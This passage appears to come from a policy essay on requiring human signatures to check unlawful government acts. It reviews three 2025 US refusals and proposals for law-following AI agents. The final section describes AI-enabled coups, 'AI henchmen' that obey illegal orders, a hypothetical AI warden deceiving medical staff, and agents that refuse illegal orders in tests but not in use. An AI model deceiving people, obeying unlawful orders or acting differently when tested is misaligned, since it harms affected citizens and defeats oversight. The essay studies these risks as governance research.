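4. A law that requires a human signature keeps at least one person who can refuse.

American judges can fine or jail people for contempt, but the marshals who make the arrests work for the Justice Department. The president can also pardon criminal contempt, as Donald Trump did in 2017 for Joe Arpaio, a former Arizona sheriff who had defied a court order.

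The second and third steps come from recent work on AI and state power. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Even dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants, according to a summary of *AI-enabled coups*. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that an elected leader seeking to become a dictator would need the army, the police and the bureaucracy, whose members might not cooperate. O'Keefe and colleagues call AI agents that would carry out illegal orders "AI henchmen".

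Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work at the Justice Department, thinks the real limit on presidents has always been practical, because officials delay orders, misread them or never learn what the president wants. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), he argues that AI could remove this limit. A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every government memo against the president's preferences. In his immigration example, a single system finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and generates an enforcement action against each one.

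Davidson and his co-authors are concerned with AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy and cyber attack, whereas Rozenshtein thinks that tools available now or within a few years would be advanced enough. For benefits and debts, even simpler software may be enough. Robodebt and Revenue NSW's garnishee orders relied on quite ordinary software and affected hundreds of thousands of people.

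The fourth step goes further than most of this work. Rozenshtein lists requiring a human in the loop for critical decisions among possible reforms, but warns that a president might ignore the requirement or officials might approve everything. O'Keefe and colleagues would rely mainly on AI that itself refuses illegal orders.

### Three refusals in 2025

In three American cases, an official refused to sign or carry out an act, or at least did not do so. None of the cases involved defiance of a court order or depended on AI, so they show only what a refusal can achieve, not whether it would stop a government that defies the courts.

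**The Treasury's payment system.** David Lebryk, a career official, was acting Treasury secretary for the first days of Trump's second term. On 24 January 2025, the incoming secretary's chief of staff asked the department to pause payments from a health programme of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The chief of staff also asked it to give Tom Krause, who led the Treasury team of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), access to the payment system, as Polantz and Mattingly report in *Musk associates sought to use critical Treasury payment system to shut down USAID spending*.

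Lebryk replied that he did not believe the Treasury had legal authority to stop a payment an agency had certified. He suggested that the State Department, which oversaw USAID, withdraw the payments itself. He also mentioned personal liability, and Krause answered that Lebryk should consider "an equal alternative liability" for not complying.

Lebryk announced his departure on 31 January. In NPR's *Federal employee of the year awarded to retired Treasury Department official* (2025), he says that nobody fired him but that it was clear he had to go. The Treasury told NPR, without giving details, that he had mischaracterised the events.

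The government soon found other ways to proceed. On 27 January, the State Department decided to review USAID's payment files before they reached the Treasury, much as Lebryk had suggested. According to the judge's opinion in *State of New York v. Trump* (Vargas, 2025), the DOGE team's work did not interrupt any USAID payments. But on 31 January the Treasury began copying files from four other accounts and sending them to the State Department for review. *Day Thirteen of the Trump-Musk Treasury Payments Crisis of 2025* (Tankus, 2025) identifies these as one account of a foreign-aid agency and three for refugee programmes.

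Career staff first searched for the files by hand, and a DOGE engineer then helped automate the work. The new check took place before agencies certified payments, so it avoided Lebryk's objection to stopping certified ones. By 10 February it had held up one payment. Three days later, Krause took over the duties of Lebryk's former post.

On 10 February 2025, Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered Danielle Sassoon, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, to seek dismissal of the corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. The government could bring the charges again later. Two days after the order, in the *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon* (2025), she told the attorney general that she could not make the request in good faith. She argued that the government was offering Adams leniency in return for help with immigration enforcement.

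Lawfare reports that Sassoon and at least six other prosecutors resigned, and that Bove signed the motion himself. The motion reached the court on 14 February, when lawyers from Washington replaced the New York prosecutors on the case.

The law also required the court's permission to dismiss the charges. In *United States of America v. Eric Adams* (2025), Judge Ho dismissed them on 2 April but barred the government from bringing them again. He wrote that everything about the case "smacks of a bargain", and that permanent dismissal would stop the government from using the charges as leverage over the mayor. He did not decide whether Adams was guilty. He could not keep the prosecution going because a court cannot force the Justice Department to prosecute, and he knew of no power to appoint an independent prosecutor except in criminal contempt cases.

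**Tax records for immigration enforcement.** The third case is less clear. In February 2025, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reportedly rejected the immigration authorities' request for the addresses of about 700,000 people. Doug O'Donnell, the acting IRS commissioner, retired at the end of the month. On 7 April, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, signed an agreement to share tax data. O'Donnell's successor, Melanie Krause, did not sign it and left the agency soon afterwards. It is unconfirmed whether she refused to sign or her superiors bypassed her.

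| Act | Delay | Who acted instead | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing USAID payments at the Treasury | Three days until the State Department took over the review; seven until the Treasury began flagging other payments | The State Department, then Treasury staff and the DOGE team | The emails, through the press; the flagging process, through sworn statements in court |
| Asking a court to dismiss the Adams charges | Four days until the motion; 51 until the ruling | Bove and lawyers from Washington | Sassoon's reasons and the terms of the proposed dismissal |
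| Agreeing to share tax data | More than five weeks after the reported rejection, though other causes may explain some of this | Bessent | A partly redacted agreement, through a lawsuit |

The Adams case is the best evidence that a second approval can change the result. The prosecutors' refusal delayed the motion by only a few days, but Judge Ho, whom the Justice Department could not replace, barred it from bringing the charges again. Ho noted that many lawyers had resigned "rather than sign" the motion, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Judge Does What He Can*. So the refusals did not save the prosecution, but they gave the court evidence of how unusual the request was.

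A refusal may achieve little if the official's superior has the legal power to sign instead, as in the tax case. American tax law lets the Treasury secretary disclose this information or delegate the power to do so, so a commissioner who refused to sign could not have stopped the secretary from signing.

In Lebryk's case, the government wanted to stop payments, and requiring a signature on every payment does not prevent that. To protect a claimant, the law must require a signature to end a benefit, as the model clause does.

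### Three objections to relying on a signer

A government that controls the software and no longer cares whether its conduct looks lawful can ignore a signature rule just as it ignores a court. But governments that resist a ruling often claim to be complying with it. An agency can argue for months about what an order to "restore the benefits" requires, while whether a named official signed is much harder to dispute.

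The signature also matters to people outside the government. If an agency orders an employer to hand over part of a worker's wages, the employer can refuse an unsigned order without judging the whole policy. A bank can likewise refuse an unsigned garnishee order, and a jailer can refuse a prisoner who arrives without a valid warrant. The protection is weakest when an agency terminates a benefit, because the agency can stop the money without anyone else's help, and the claimant then cannot pay the rent even if the termination has no legal effect.

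**A government can replace anyone who refuses.** Scotten, one of the prosecutors on the Adams case, told Bove in the *Resignation Letter of Hagan Scotten* (2025) that Bove would eventually find someone to file the motion.

Replacing an official who refuses to sign still takes time, and a few days may be enough for a court to issue an emergency order or for a newspaper to publish the emails. The next official also learns from the refusal that someone with experience thought the act unlawful, and will find it harder to claim good faith later.

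Personal liability gives the replacement another reason to hesitate. O'Keefe and colleagues note that American officials can face criminal charges, and sometimes civil suits, for violating people's rights. But they add that immunity often protects officials, especially federal ones, from paying damages, and a president can pardon federal crimes. Krause's reply to Lebryk shows that a government can also threaten officials with liability for refusing. Certifying officers have a more definite reason to refuse, because they must repay unlawful payments.

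**One signer can approve thousands of acts if the law allows batch approval.** A government then needs only one willing official, however many people its policy affects. Limiting how many cases each official may sign makes this harder. Suppose an agency wants to end 10,000 benefits unlawfully in a month with 20 working days, and no official may sign more than 50 terminations a day. The agency then needs ten willing officials. The limit would also require ten officials for 10,000 lawful terminations, so a legislature would have to pay for the extra signers even when the government obeyed the law.

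An official who can block an unlawful order can also block a lawful one. Defenders of the unitary executive, the theory that the president should control the whole executive branch, argue that only the president answers to the entire nation. Rozenshtein finds this argument weak and suspects that friction inside the bureaucracy helps prevent tyranny. But voters who elected a government to change benefit rules would reasonably object if a clerk who disliked the change could stop it. Officials should therefore be able to refuse an order because it is illegal, but not because they disagree with the policy, and a court should be able to settle a disputed refusal quickly.

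### When a signer can make a difference

A signer is most useful under four conditions, and the 2025 cases met them only in part.

**The law must impose a duty to refuse.** Sassoon could point to her oath, the Justice Department's manual and the professional rules for lawyers. A benefits official usually has less to rely on. A statute could require officials to refuse any act that a court has prohibited and to send the court their written reasons. They would then not need to defend the refusal as a personal choice. The duty would be harder to apply where no court had ruled, since the official might be wrong about the law.

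**The signer must be able to stay in post.** Lebryk and Sassoon both left, after which the government could proceed without them. A law could prohibit dismissing an official for refusing in good faith to sign, and prevent anyone else from signing the disputed act until a court had ruled. Preventing others from signing is more important, because compensating a dismissed official does not restore anyone's benefit.

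In the United States, such protection might be unconstitutional for some officials. A Jotwell review of Nathaniel Donahue's *Officers at Common Law* describes the Supreme Court as increasingly committed to presidential control of executive officials. Opponents of that view argue that Congress may shield some officials from the president's direction. Having a judge give the second approval, as in the Adams case, avoids much of the problem, but courts could not approve every benefit termination.

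**Several signers must decide independently.** Suppose nine in ten officials would refuse an unlawful order, and each decides independently. If any one of 20 officials may sign, the chance that at least one agrees is about 88%. If three particular officials must all sign, and the government cannot replace them, the chance that all three agree is one in 1,000.

Real officials influence one another. The resignations over the Adams case may have encouraged more resignations, while a few dismissals could frighten everyone else into signing. A government may also be able to identify loyal signers in advance. Rozenshtein reports that DOGE used an AI model to classify federal employees' replies to an email about leaving their jobs, and warns that similar tools could assess loyalty or dissent. The three signers should therefore work for different bodies and be appointed by different people.

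**A required signer can stop an action only if the system cannot carry it out without approval.** The Treasury's payment system comes closer to this than a signature on paper does, because agencies must certify payments electronically before the Treasury processes them.

But someone has to administer any such barrier. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) found that the Treasury's payments bureau accidentally gave a DOGE employee the ability to change data in the certification system, including payment amounts, for about a day, though he did not use it. The mistake happened because the access request was confusing and there was no process to check that the permissions granted matched those approved. A government could also order an administrator to remove the barrier deliberately. Changes to the approval system should therefore need a second signature too, preferably from someone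 outside the agency.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks on a computer) and require developers to build them to obey those duties. If a court had ordered benefits to continue, an agent that administered them would refuse to end them, even if its agency told it to. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that governments should verify that agents will obey such duties before giving them public power.

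Under the proposal, the AI could check every case, which is a clear advantage over a human signer. It would not get tired, and it would have no pension to lose. Older proposals for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate each law into code, but current systems can read and reason about legal texts. Some AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues also explain why existing remedies would not be enough if AI replaced officials. In their example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner permanently loses some eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages, but might have nobody to sue if an AI warden deceived the medical staff in the same way, because the AI is not a legal person and the state may be immune.

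They take no firm position on when governments should avoid AI agents altogether. But they doubt that a broad ban would be wise, because it would give up better public services and might leave a government unable to supervise private AI systems or keep up with foreign rivals.

The AI would first have to know what the law requires. That is fairly easy when a court has prohibited a particular termination, but harder in a dispute like Lebryk's, where officials disagreed about the Treasury's powers. Rozenshtein points out that developers still need to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. If they teach it to follow the government's own lawyers, the AI may approve the orders it should refuse.

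The government may also control what the AI knows. If someone falsely tells it that an appeal court has suspended a ruling, it might resume the terminations in good faith. A human signer can believe the same lie, but can also call the court or read about the case in a newspaper. Developers could give the AI direct access to court records, though the agency might still be able to cut off that access.

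*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether the proposal is technically feasible as well as legally sound. Feasibility is hard to test, because an agent that refuses illegal orders in a test might not refuse them in use, particularly if it can tell the two apart. An agency could keep testing the AI with invented orders while it was in use, but a government that wanted an obedient system would have little reason to check whether it obeyed illegal orders.

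A government that defies the courts could also choose a different system. Rozenshtein notes that the maker of an openly available model cannot stop a government from using it, and a government with enough technical staff could retrain such a model to be more obedient. A statute could prohibit this, but a government willing to defy the courts might ignore the statute too. The prohibition would then depend on engineers refusing to retrain the model, which is again a human safeguard.

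Thousands of copies of one model may also behave like a single signer. If an instruction gets one copy to end a benefit unlawfully, it will probably work on the others. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This would help if an act needed approval from more than one supplier's system, but not if the agency could send each order to whichever system would approve it.

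An AI's refusal is also easier to hide. Lebryk's emails reached the press, and Sassoon wrote to the attorney general, but an AI's refusal might leave only an entry in a log that the agency controls. A law could require the system to send each refusal automatically to a court or ombudsman, and to hold the order until someone outside the agency has examined it.
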